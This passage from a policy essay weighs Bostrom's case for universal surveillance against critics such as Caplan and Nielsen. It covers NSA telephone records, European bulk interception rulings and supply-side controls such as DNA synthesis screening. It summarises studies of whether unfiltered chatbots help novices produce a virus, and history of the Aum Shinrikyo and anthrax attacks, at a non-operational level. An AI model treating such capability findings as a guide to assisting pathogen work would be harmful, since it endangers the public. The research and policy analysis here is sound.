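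Bostrom claims only that if easy mass destruction becomes possible, preventing it may take surveillance on this scale. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The less probable the hypothesis is, the weaker the reason it gives for surveillance, and Bostrom does not say whether surveillance would be desirable overall. Critics nonetheless often treat the panopticon as his recommendation. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, looks for other remedies but also complains that some critics have misunderstood Bostrom on this point. The mistake is understandable, because a hurried reader may remember only the statement in Bostrom's summary for policymakers that a general defence against such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

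Part of the argument bears on decisions today, because a surveillance system would take years to build, whereas instructions for a weapon could spread online in hours or days. Bostrom therefore discusses building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that a later government could use it for other purposes.

### Persson and Savulescu on privacy

Seven years earlier, two other philosophers, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, made a related argument in their book *Unfit for the Future*. They argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools and is poorly suited to modern technology. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, they point out that in the middle of the last century a few states gained the power to destroy the world, and predict that in this century "perhaps millions" of people will gain the power to destroy life on Earth. They think liberal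 democracies are especially vulnerable because the freedom and privacy they give everyone also protect the few who would misuse such power. The book's main proposal is to improve people's moral dispositions, by biomedical means if necessary. But Persson and Savulescu also defend more surveillance, and deny that people have a moral right to privacy that would rule it out.

In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu deny a moral right to privacy only in a narrow sense, as a right that other people not acquire certain true beliefs about you. Nobody forms beliefs at will, they argue, so nobody can have a duty not to form them. But people do choose how to get information and how to use it, and those acts can violate rights. Persson and Savulescu defend the same distinction in *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy*. They also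 accept legal rights to privacy that serve the common good. A state may outlaw stalking, for instance, because someone who follows a stranger for weeks is probably planning something the victim would not agree to.

Jan Christoph Bublitz, a critic of Persson and Savulescu, uses "privacy" to mean protection against both the unlicensed collection and the unlicensed use of private information. If the word means that, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. A compulsory neck sensor would collect information for the state to use, so people could have rights against the sensor even on Persson and Savulescu's account. Their reasoning about stalkers also applies to a government that follows every resident all day, unless it can show that residents would accept its purpose.

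### How many people want mass death

The argument for watching everyone needs four premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass death, and the threat of punishment will not stop them.
2. Technology will allow one person or a small group to cause it.
3. Defences such as vaccines will not limit the damage enough.
4. Nothing short of watching everyone will stop the attackers in time.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide. He cites no count or survey for this figure. Persson and Savulescu reason similarly. As their critic John Harris summarises their argument in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the fraction of people who want to do large-scale harm may be tiny, but a huge population is bound to contain some of them.

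A person with this wish is dangerous only if he or she also has the ability. The formula for random inspections applies here too. If N people have the ability, and each independently has a probability p of wanting to use it, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the chance is about 1% when 10,000 people have the ability, 63% when a million have it, and nearly 100% when ten million have it. On these assumptions, the spread of ability can turn a small risk into a near certainty even if people become no more malicious.

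However, ability and motive may not be independent. Advanced biology takes years to learn, among colleagues who may notice that something is wrong. Many violent groups also want territory, money or revenge on a particular enemy, and a pandemic that killed their own supporters would not serve those aims. But Bostrom points out that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that somebody would try, but the figure of one in a million is a guess.

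Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows within several powers of ten how many attackers a disaster would take. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 to 10% of the uncertainty if it spans three to six powers of ten with equal weight on each.

Ćirković objects that the number of would-be attackers is not fixed and that surveillance could raise it. He proposes that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant fraction of the people who come to want destruction. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He supports the idea with the novel and with historical writing on totalitarianism, neither of which shows how large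 the effect would be.

### Whether a small group could cause it

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a private group trying to use biological weapons. In the early 1990s the sect's members sprayed what they believed to be botulinum toxin from vehicles in the Tokyo area, and in 1993 they released anthrax bacteria from a building in the city. These attacks caused no known deaths. Genetic analysis later matched the anthrax to a strain used in animal vaccines. The sect's chemical weapons were deadlier, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

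The 2001 anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five of them. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible, had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. He died in 2008, before prosecutors charged him. If the FBI was right, one skilled insider succeeded where a rich sect had failed, which suggests that experience and access to good material mattered more than money.

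Neither case came close to devastation, and neither could have, because anthrax and botulinum toxin do not spread from person to person as influenza does. The two cases show that making and releasing a biological agent is difficult, but they are little help in estimating how many people a contagious agent could kill. As far as anyone knows, no private group has ever made a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

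AI might lower the barrier by supplying the skill that Aum lacked. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best large language models (LLMs, the systems behind AI chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that biologists commonly use to carry genes into cells, and it carried only the gene for a fluorescent protein.

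In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Chatbots were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

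AI may still have helped, despite this result. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together. Although lack of hands-on skill stopped most participants, nine beginners still finished the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher.

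AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of such tasks. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Earlier tests found little benefit. The review cites an OpenAI evaluation in which GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most a mild advantage, which could have been due to chance, and a RAND exercise in which AI made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans. The tasks in these studies differ too much to establish a trend, but the newest study is less reassuring than the older ones.

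*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that experts from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. The anthrax letters suggest that trained people deserve at least as much attention as beginners, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues studied beginners and cannot measure either effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The evidence so far does not show that one untrained person could cause a pandemic, but it is unclear how long that will remain true.

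### Whether defence could keep up

A dangerous technology will not devastate civilisation if people can protect themselves cheaply and quickly. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) calls simple instructions that would let almost anyone cause catastrophic damage "recipes for ruin". He argues that whether such recipes exist depends on the state of the world as well as on the laws of physics. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant materials.

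Bostrom accepts part of this. He favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as disease monitoring and better air filtration. But he doubts this would be enough where attackers keep their advantage no matter how far both sides advance.

One difficulty is that vaccines take time to develop. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Western regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. This was a record, but by then governments had reported more than 1.5 million deaths. Another difficulty is that defenders have to protect people everywhere from an attacker who needs to release a pathogen only once, in one place. Masks and filtered air work against germs that nobody has identified yet, but someone has to buy the masks and install the filters before the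 attack. Nielsen notes that markets supply too little protection of this sort, because safety is largely a public good.

Some critics argue, against Bostrom, that good vaccines and protective equipment would be enough. If they are right about a particular pathogen, it is not a black ball, and his argument does not apply to it. Their objection makes his hypothesis less likely to be true, but does not refute his claim about what would follow if it were true.

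### Whether less than total surveillance would do

Bostrom considers several narrower measures. Secrecy fails once somebody else makes the same discovery. Controls on materials work well for plutonium but would be useless against a weapon made of household goods. Punishment does not deter people willing to die. He concludes that none of these is a general solution but suggests starting with partial ones, including background checks on laboratory staff, licences for amateur biologists, and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order.

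The United States has tightened the vetting of people who work with the most dangerous pathogens since the anthrax letters. Bostrom sees two gaps in such rules. An attacker can look for a country with weaker rules, and the rules protect samples of microbes more than the information needed to make them. Common international standards and controls on access to the most sensitive data could narrow both gaps without surveillance of the general population. In a note, Bostrom mentions a version of the panopticon in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the sensor. This would spare most people but miss any attacker not on the list.

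The case for watching everyone therefore applies only to weapons that are devastating, easy to make and made from things found everywhere. Biological weapons do not fit this description today, because few people have the skill to make them and some of the supplies come from specialist companies. They could fit it later if AI or automated laboratories replaced that skill and the supplies became common.

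Universal surveillance would also have to work, which Bostrom says depends on how long an attacker's preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can tell them from innocent activity. Telling them apart is hard in biology. A camera would show someone moving clear liquid from one tube to another, but the difference between a medicine and a weapon might lie in a DNA sequence. Bostrom notes that the sensors would also record everything on people's screens, so they might capture the sequence. But if the sequence is what matters, monitors could look for it in DNA orders without filming everyone's daily life.

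### Proposed alternatives

Ćirković proposes adding two "modest" measures to Bostrom's framework. One is to resist totalitarianism and deradicalise potential attackers. The other is to map how technologies depend on one another, so that researchers can identify dangerous technologies before anyone develops them. He compares this to the way a mechanic who knows how a car's parts fit together can find a fault without monitoring every part. Critics might call the mapping impossibly complex, but he replies that experts have often declared feasible technologies impossible.

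A more serious difficulty is that a detailed map of undiscovered weapons would help anyone who wanted to build one. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself create an "information hazard", a danger that arises from spreading true information. Keeping the map secret would reduce the danger, but outsiders could not then check the restrictions officials based on it. Ćirković concedes that in an unlucky world something like the panopticon might still be necessary.

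Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously, but contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilisation is extremely unlikely to acquire technologies that make its end almost inevitable, even with today's limited policing and governance. He regards the two as ends of a continuum. No ordinary experiment could decide between them because they concern all possible future technologies, and he thinks people's views depend heavily on intuitions from their own fields. He doubts that any benefit would justify universal surveillance and suspects that there are other solutions, though he does not yet know which is the most promising.

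Nielsen also asks whether anyone could design surveillance that protects liberty. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic threats and leave people at least as free as they are now. He finds it encouraging that so few people have tried, because there are still obvious improvements to make. Most existing systems have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among parties with different motives. Bostrom has a similar idea, in which several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate, and officials would see only what they needed to make a decision. Neither has produced a working design.

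They also differ on timing. Nielsen thinks such an extreme measure is best considered when the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. Bostrom worries that by then nobody would have time to build the system.

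## The case that the monitoring power is the greater danger

Bostrom concedes that a later government could misuse a surveillance system built to prevent catastrophe. Some critics consider that misuse a bigger danger than the catastrophe, because a state that can watch everyone might never lose power. The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known version of this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Ćirković edited.

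### Why past tyrannies ended

A totalitarian regime tries to control almost every part of life, including what people think. In draft extracts posted on the blog Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that the main such regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes are always short-lived or the world has been lucky.

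Caplan thinks luck played a large part. Apart from foreign armies, the main threat to a totalitarian regime is succession, because the next leader may not believe in the system. A regime could try to shield future leaders from outside ideas, but while freer countries exist, isolation leaves it dangerously far behind them. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its leaders safely, and nobody could invade it. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. Universal surveillance might well help, since a ruler who can hear officials' private conversations can promote loyal officials and remove the rest.

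Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* that people mistreated by their national government can sometimes move abroad, but nobody could leave a world government.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century. He admits that the figure involves guesswork, and in Econlib (2008) he writes that he has never lost a night's sleep over the prospect. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Somin guesses that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranks the problem somewhat below its top priorities. It argues in its overview, *Stable totalitarianism*, that a regime would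 first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and that several of the steps are unlikely.

In Caplan's "particularly scary scenario", exaggerated fears of doom become the reason for creating a world government, which then turns totalitarian. Chemical inspections and chip registries are a long way from this, but Bostrom's full remedy is much closer because it would police every individual and create an authority that can overrule every state. If permanent tyranny and a devastating attack were equally bad, such a system would be worth having only if it lowered the chance of the attack by more than it raised the chance of tyranny. Estimates of both changes are guesses, so neither side can settle the argument by pointing to the size of the disaster it fears.

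A government with this power might also fail to use it to prevent disasters. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay against Bostrom's panopticon, compares this to farm subsidies. Economists have long considered them wasteful, but almost every country still pays them because they benefit a small, politically active group. A state that watched everyone could stay rich and powerful without stopping any pandemics, so its rulers might have little reason to prioritize prevention.

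### How AI makes watching cheaper

Surveillance used to take a lot of labour. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and about 180,000 informants, which together made one for every 60 inhabitants. Even this was too few to follow everyone closely. Just listening to one person for 16 waking hours a day takes two people on eight-hour shifts.

Software can do most of the work of surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a "dramatic reduction" in the cost and labour of surveillance at scale, and notes that governments without an authoritarian history are building such systems too. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites a warning that language models could cheaply sort people's messages for political dissent. People who believe a government is doing this may censor themselves, even if no official reads what they write.

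Secret police officers can refuse orders, warn their targets or talk to journalists. Automating surveillance weakens this safeguard because fewer people are needed to run it.

### Five million false alarms

Suppose that the world has 5 billion adults and that 500 of them, or one in ten million, are planning mass murder. A test correctly flags 99% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. No known test for violent intentions is nearly this good. It would catch 0.99 × 500 = 495 of the plotters. It would also flag 0.001 × 4,999,999,500 innocent people, or about 5 million. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is therefore

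495 / (495 + 5,000,000) ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. For half of the flagged people to be dangerous, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in ten million.

A surveillance system would also repeat the test. If it ran once a day and its errors were independent from day to day, an innocent adult's chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%, and roughly 1.5 billion people would be falsely flagged.

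Further tests could shorten the list. If a second test were just as accurate and made independent mistakes, about 490 plotters and 5,000 innocent people would remain. A third such test would leave about 485 plotters and five innocent people. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A vaccine researcher who grows viruses, orders DNA and reads about past epidemics for work could look suspicious on every test.

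The burden of false alarms also depends on how long it takes to clear each person. At 40 hours each, one round of 5 million alarms would occupy more than 100,000 investigators for a year. If an officer could clear each person by watching a minute of video, fewer than 50 officers would be enough, though video would rarely settle a biological case. A supporter of Bostrom's system could also reply that preventing a billion deaths would justify even the larger number of investigators. The calculation doesn't refute that reply, but it shows that nearly everyone who came under suspicion would be innocent.

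### What the American telephone-records programme achieved

For more than a decade, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, whether or not it suspected the people concerned of anything. The records listed the numbers and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The president alone authorised the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. From 2006 a secret court approved it under Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, which dealt with obtaining business records. The public learned about it in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents.

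The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent agency within the US government, examined the programme with access to classified material. According to its report, an analyst began a search with a "seed", usually a telephone number. One of 22 officials first had to find reasonable suspicion that the seed was connected with terrorism. The analyst could then see the calls of everyone who had been in contact with the seed, of those people's contacts, and of the contacts' contacts. With 75 new contacts for each number, three such steps lead to 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000 numbers. The Board calculated that, at the 2012 rate of about 300 seeds a year, the results would cover more than 120 million telephone numbers.

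The Board could not find "a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It supplied extra leads about known suspects, but these mostly duplicated the FBI's own work. It also helped officials establish that some foreign plots had no American connection. Between May 2006 and May 2009 the NSA sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 telephone numbers.

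The Board found no evidence of deliberate abuse, but it concluded that the programme lacked a valid legal basis and was likely to deter people from lawful contacts, such as those between journalists and their sources. Its chairman told Congress that a programme that intrudes so much on privacy needs strong evidence that it works (Medine 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with parts of the analysis and opposed ending the programme before the government had an adequate alternative.

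In January 2014 President Barack Obama cut the three steps to two and required a judge to approve each seed, except in emergencies. In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which barred bulk collection under this authority. The NSA could still obtain the records of a target's contacts, and of their contacts, from telephone companies.

The narrower programme did little better. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program* (2020), the NSA cited the records in 15 intelligence reports over four years, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. Telephone companies also repeatedly sent faulty data. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 and deleted the records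 it had collected.

This record should make governments sceptical when an agency says it needs everyone's data, but it does not directly test Bostrom's proposal. The NSA started from known suspects and said it did not search for suspicious patterns in the population. Telephone records also contain little information about laboratory work. Serious plots are rare, so even a useful programme might go years without stopping one. Some people have suggested that the programme could have alerted the government to one of the hijackers before the 2001 attacks, but nobody can test that claim.

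### How monitoring powers spread to new uses

Critics of surveillance often warn of "mission creep", in which officials gradually extend a power beyond its original purpose. The telephone programme never became a general police tool, but its rules did loosen. In 2012 the secret court let the NSA automatically copy the results of all approved searches into a second database, the "corporate store", which could hold the records of much of the country. Analysts had to suspect a person before running the first search on their number, but they could search the corporate store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose without such suspicion. The court's orders did not require an auditable record of those later searches.

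British local councils offer a plainer example. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which also governed interception by the intelligence agencies, let many public bodies carry out covert surveillance. In 2008 Poole Borough Council used it to follow a family for about three weeks, because officials suspected the parents of lying about their address to get a child into a popular school. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance was unlawful, and Parliament later required councils to get a magistrate's approval.

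Emergency measures can quickly expand beyond their original purpose. In 2020 Singapore's government promised to use data from its COVID-19 app, TraceTogether, only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. After public criticism, Parliament limited police access to investigations of serious crimes, a use that the original promise had ruled out.

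In both cases, officials who were not would-be dictators used a tool they already had on a problem that seemed important to them. A database for preventing pandemics would attract similar requests, and a police officer who wanted to use it in a murder case would have a sympathetic argument.

### Warrants for chemical inspectors

International inspections can respect limits on searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and officials normally need a judge's warrant to enter private premises without consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the United States to admit international inspectors to its chemical plants, most of which are privately owned. Before the United States ratified it in 1997, lawyers had to work out what would happen if an owner refused to let inspectors in.

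The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* (1996) concluded that the inspections would be constitutional if, except in emergencies, the government first obtained the owner's consent, an administrative warrant or a criminal search warrant. A criminal warrant requires probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. An administrative warrant doesn't require suspicion of the owner, but a judge must find that officials chose the site under reasonable general rules. American fire and workplace inspectors use similar administrative warrants.

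Congress wrote this solution into law. Under the U.S. Code, the government must give the judge the information it has on why the inspectorate chose the site and a sworn statement that the inspection meets the legal conditions. If the statement is adequate, the judge must issue the administrative warrant promptly. For a challenge inspection, the Senate insisted on a criminal warrant if the owner refuses. This protects owners better, but another country's suspicion may not amount to probable cause. The convention allows for this by letting a host take account of its constitutional duties on searches when it grants access.

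A witness from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, agreed with the law professor John Yoo that the inspections would unconstitutionally transfer sovereignty to an international organisation. A warrant does little to answer that objection, because it protects a plant's owner from an arbitrary search but still lets foreign officials in. With warrants, however, a country can accept intrusive inspections without giving its police a general right to enter homes and laboratories. The same procedure could cover data centres and commercial biology laboratories, although a judge would need clear rules for choosing which ones to inspect.

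### What the European court required of bulk interception

The European Court of Human Rights has taken a different approach from Congress. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), campaign groups and journalists challenged Britain's bulk interception of communications. According to the court's *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the judges found unanimously that the regime had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. But according to 11KBW's *Judgment given by Grand Chamber of ECtHR in Big Brother Watch* (2021), the court also held that bulk interception can be lawful in principle, and gave states wide discretion in deciding whether they need it but less in choosing the safeguards.

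The court reasoned that the intrusion grows as officials move from intercepting messages to searching them, then to reading and keeping them. It therefore required "end-to-end safeguards" at every stage. A body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the outset. Officials must state the kinds of search terms they will use, and need further internal approval for terms that identify a particular person. An independent authority must supervise the operation, and people must have a way to challenge it afterwards.

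In judging a regime, the court considers eight matters:

1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which officials may intercept an individual's communications;
3. the procedure for authorisation;
4. the procedure for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions for sharing it;
6. the limits on how long officials may intercept and keep it;
7. supervision by an independent authority;
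8. independent review after the event.

Britain failed mainly because a government minister, rather than an independent body, authorised interception, and because controls over search terms were weak. The court judged the rules as they stood in 2017, and Britain has since introduced approval by judicial commissioners.

Some lawyers wanted the court to go further. *Not So Grand* (2021), a critical commentary from the Information Law and Policy Centre, points out that the court no longer treats access to stored data as a separate interference with privacy. A more basic objection is that none of the eight criteria covers whether the surveillance works. A well-documented bulk programme could meet them all and still achieve as little as the American one did. The judgment also binds only the members of the Council of Europe, which include neither the United States nor China. A worldwide monitoring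 agency would need similar rules in its own treaty and a court with the power to enforce them.

### Three replies from supporters of monitoring

Supporters of limited monitoring can accept most of this criticism, because it concerns systems that collect data about everyone. Suppose that half of the 500 plotters in the earlier example are among one million people with specialist training and access to equipment. The same test on this group would flag about 248 plotters and 1,000 innocent people, so about one suspect in five would be a plotter, instead of one in 10,000. But it would miss the 250 plotters outside the group. Targeting therefore works well only while mass destruction requires skills or supplies that few people have, a condition Bostrom fears will disappear.

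Experience gives this reply some support. The E Pluribus Unum blog post *PCLOB issues report on U.S. government surveillance under Section 702 of FISA* reports that the oversight board which found so little value in bulk telephone records judged another programme, aimed at foreigners abroad, to be a strong and effective counterterrorism tool. But a legal requirement to name a target does not keep a programme small. In 2018, under the reformed telephone law, the NSA obtained only 14 court orders but collected more than 434 million records on 19 million numbers. Some of the records were duplicates, but the NSA still collected records on an average of more than a million numbers per order.

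Another reply is that a catastrophe could destroy liberty faster than monitoring would. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and within months the US government began collecting telephone records in bulk. After an engineered pandemic that killed millions, frightened voters might accept much harsher measures, written by officials with little time to think about safeguards. Rules that prevented such an attack would therefore protect freedom as well as lives. Caplan would answer that few problems have turned out to be as intolerable as people thought, and that governments underrate inaction. His main example is poverty, which some countries escaped through gradual growth. His argument is less persuasive for a contagious disease, where a few weeks' delay can lead to many deaths.

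One commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* raises, but does not recommend, a compromise in which unusually strong surveillance would be temporary and limited to particular activities. The limit on activities is more dependable than the limit on time. Short expiry dates did not end the early telephone programme, which President George W. Bush reauthorised every 30 to 45 days for more than four years.

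Supporters can also point out that independent oversight has worked. The American board obtained secret files and published an unwelcome conclusion, and Congress ended bulk collection the following year. When legal doubts arose about the later programme, the NSA reported its errors to the court and chose the narrower reading of its powers. However, the board got its first full-time chairman only days before Snowden's documents appeared, almost twelve years after the attacks. Until then, the judges who approved the programme had heard only from the government's lawyers. Oversight worked once the public knew what to ask about, which it learned through an illegal leak. Oversight also depends on the government's tolerance. In January 2025 President Donald Trump removed three of the board's members, which left it without a quorum.

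### How to tell that a narrow regime is spreading

A treaty on AI or biology could require its monitors to publish figures that would expose such a change early. The most useful is probably the number of people whose data they hold for each site or suspect they have approved. If it rises while the number of approved targets stays the same, the monitors hold data on more bystanders. The table lists other warning signs, each with a precedent and an example of how it might look under a future agreement.

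| Warning sign | Precedent | Possible form in AI or biology |
|---|---|---|
| Officials search old data without new suspicion | The NSA's corporate store | Police browse past DNA orders to see who bought what |
| New agencies or purposes gain access | Singapore's contact-tracing data | Tax or immigration officials use a register of chip owners |
| Minor offences justify the power | Poole's school investigation | Inspectors report small licensing errors to prosecutors |
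| Temporary powers keep being renewed | Presidential renewals from 2001 to 2006 | Emergency checks on laboratory staff become permanent |
| The public cannot find the power in the law | Section 215 before 2013 | A secret ruling extends "data centre" to home computers |

Some growth in monitoring would be legitimate. If dangerous AI training came to need fewer chips, an agreement might have to cover smaller data centres. Legislators could approve that change openly, based on evidence that the old limit no longer worked, and set a new expiry date. If monitors began to collect private messages from people who own no regulated chips and order no DNA, the regime would have moved from controlling dangerous equipment to watching the population, even if no single official had decided that it should.

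## The case for watching supplies instead of people

Monitoring can be limited to dangerous equipment only if the danger depends on equipment or some other input that few people can supply. If it does, monitors can track that input and leave the general population alone. Supporters of this middle position take both Bostrom's and Caplan's fears seriously, but think that checks on what people buy could stop most attackers without creating a state that watches everyone.

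### When a supply is worth watching

Such checks work well under three conditions. First, few organisations must supply the input, so that monitors have few places to inspect. Second, violators must not be able to substitute something else easily. Third, the checks must cover every supplier, since a violator needs only one that is not checked. Plutonium meets these conditions fairly well. The most advanced AI chips, which come from a handful of factories, also do for now. The glass and batteries in Bostrom's imaginary bomb meet none of them.

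American controls on cold medicine show what happens when an input only partly meets the conditions. Some cold medicines contain pseudoephedrine, which criminals turn into methamphetamine. In 2006 a federal law moved these medicines behind the counter and made buyers show identification and sign a logbook. State and federal controls suppressed many small laboratories for a time, and police recorded about 7,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2007, down from about 24,000 in 2004. By 2010 the number had risen to about 15,000, partly because producers recruited groups of people who each bought the legal amount. Mexican producers switched to other chemicals. The controls also created a register of ordinary people with colds, because pseudoephedrine, unlike plutonium, has millions of innocent buyers.

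### Whether more security must cost privacy

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, argued in a 2018 talk that people debating surveillance put too much effort into choosing between privacy and security and too little into reducing the conflict between them. He imagined a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. If the officer opens the bag, he also sees everything else the owner is carrying. A bomb-sniffing dog lets him check for a bomb without seeing the rest. The owner can also hear whether the dog barks, so the officer cannot easily invent an alert.

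Garfinkel acknowledged that the example depends on an accurate dog. In a 2011 experiment at the University of California, Davis, 18 handlers and their dogs made 144 searches of rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. The handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of the searches. False alerts give officers an excuse to open bags, so a detector's error rate matters as much as how little it reveals.

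Garfinkel's other main example was a robber who strikes three banks. The police used to find such a person by collecting the records of every phone near each bank, often from tens of thousands of people, and looking for a number that appeared near all three. A technique called secure multiparty computation lets several organisations calculate a joint answer without showing one another their data. With it, the phone companies could give the police only the one or two numbers that appear on all three lists. The National Security Agency's telephone programme instead collected everyone's records first and searched them afterwards.

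Garfinkel also expected automation to make surveillance easier to hold to account. Auditors can inspect a program's source code and measure its error rate, and a program would not spy on a former girlfriend, as some agency employees did. This is a fair point about petty abuse, but it does not address the worry that automation removes officials who might refuse an unlawful order. He claimed only that governments can reduce the trade-off, and he thought it implausible that no trade-off exists.

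*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which Garfinkel co-wrote, developed the idea into a general framework. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed rules on who may know what, when, and for what use. Three problems usually make this difficult. Anyone who receives a copy of data can misuse it (the copy problem). People often have to reveal more than the question requires, as when a driving licence shows a doorman the holder's address as well as her age (the bundling problem). And an overseer who sees everything in order to prevent misuse needs an overseer too (the recursive oversight problem).

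The framework has five components. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an order for made-to-order DNA, the main case in biology.

| Component | What it guarantees | In a DNA order |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | A party can process information without seeing it | The screening service cannot read the sequence |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the answer to the hidden information | A refusal does not expose the rest of the hazard list |
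| Input verification | The recipient can trust the source of the information | A certificate shows that a laboratory has permission to work with a virus |
| Output verification | Outsiders can check that the processing followed the rules | A signed receipt shows that the supplier screened the order |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | Several independent operators each hold part of a secret key |

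Trask and colleagues warn that these tools are morally neutral. A government could use secure multiparty computation to find a bank robber, but could just as easily use it to find everyone who attended three protests. The cryptography limits what officials learn from each question, but a law or treaty still has to limit which questions they can ask.

### From order to refusal

Gene synthesis means making DNA from a sequence that a customer supplies. Researchers use it for vaccines, cancer treatments and much else. In 2002 scientists assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA for the first time, at a cost of more than $10 per base pair, or letter of the genetic sequence. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024). Gene synthesis screening means checking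 each order and the customer who placed it before supplying the DNA.

A customer, usually a laboratory, uploads a sequence and gives a name, an institution and a delivery address. The supplier's software compares the sequence, piece by piece, with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing and go into production.

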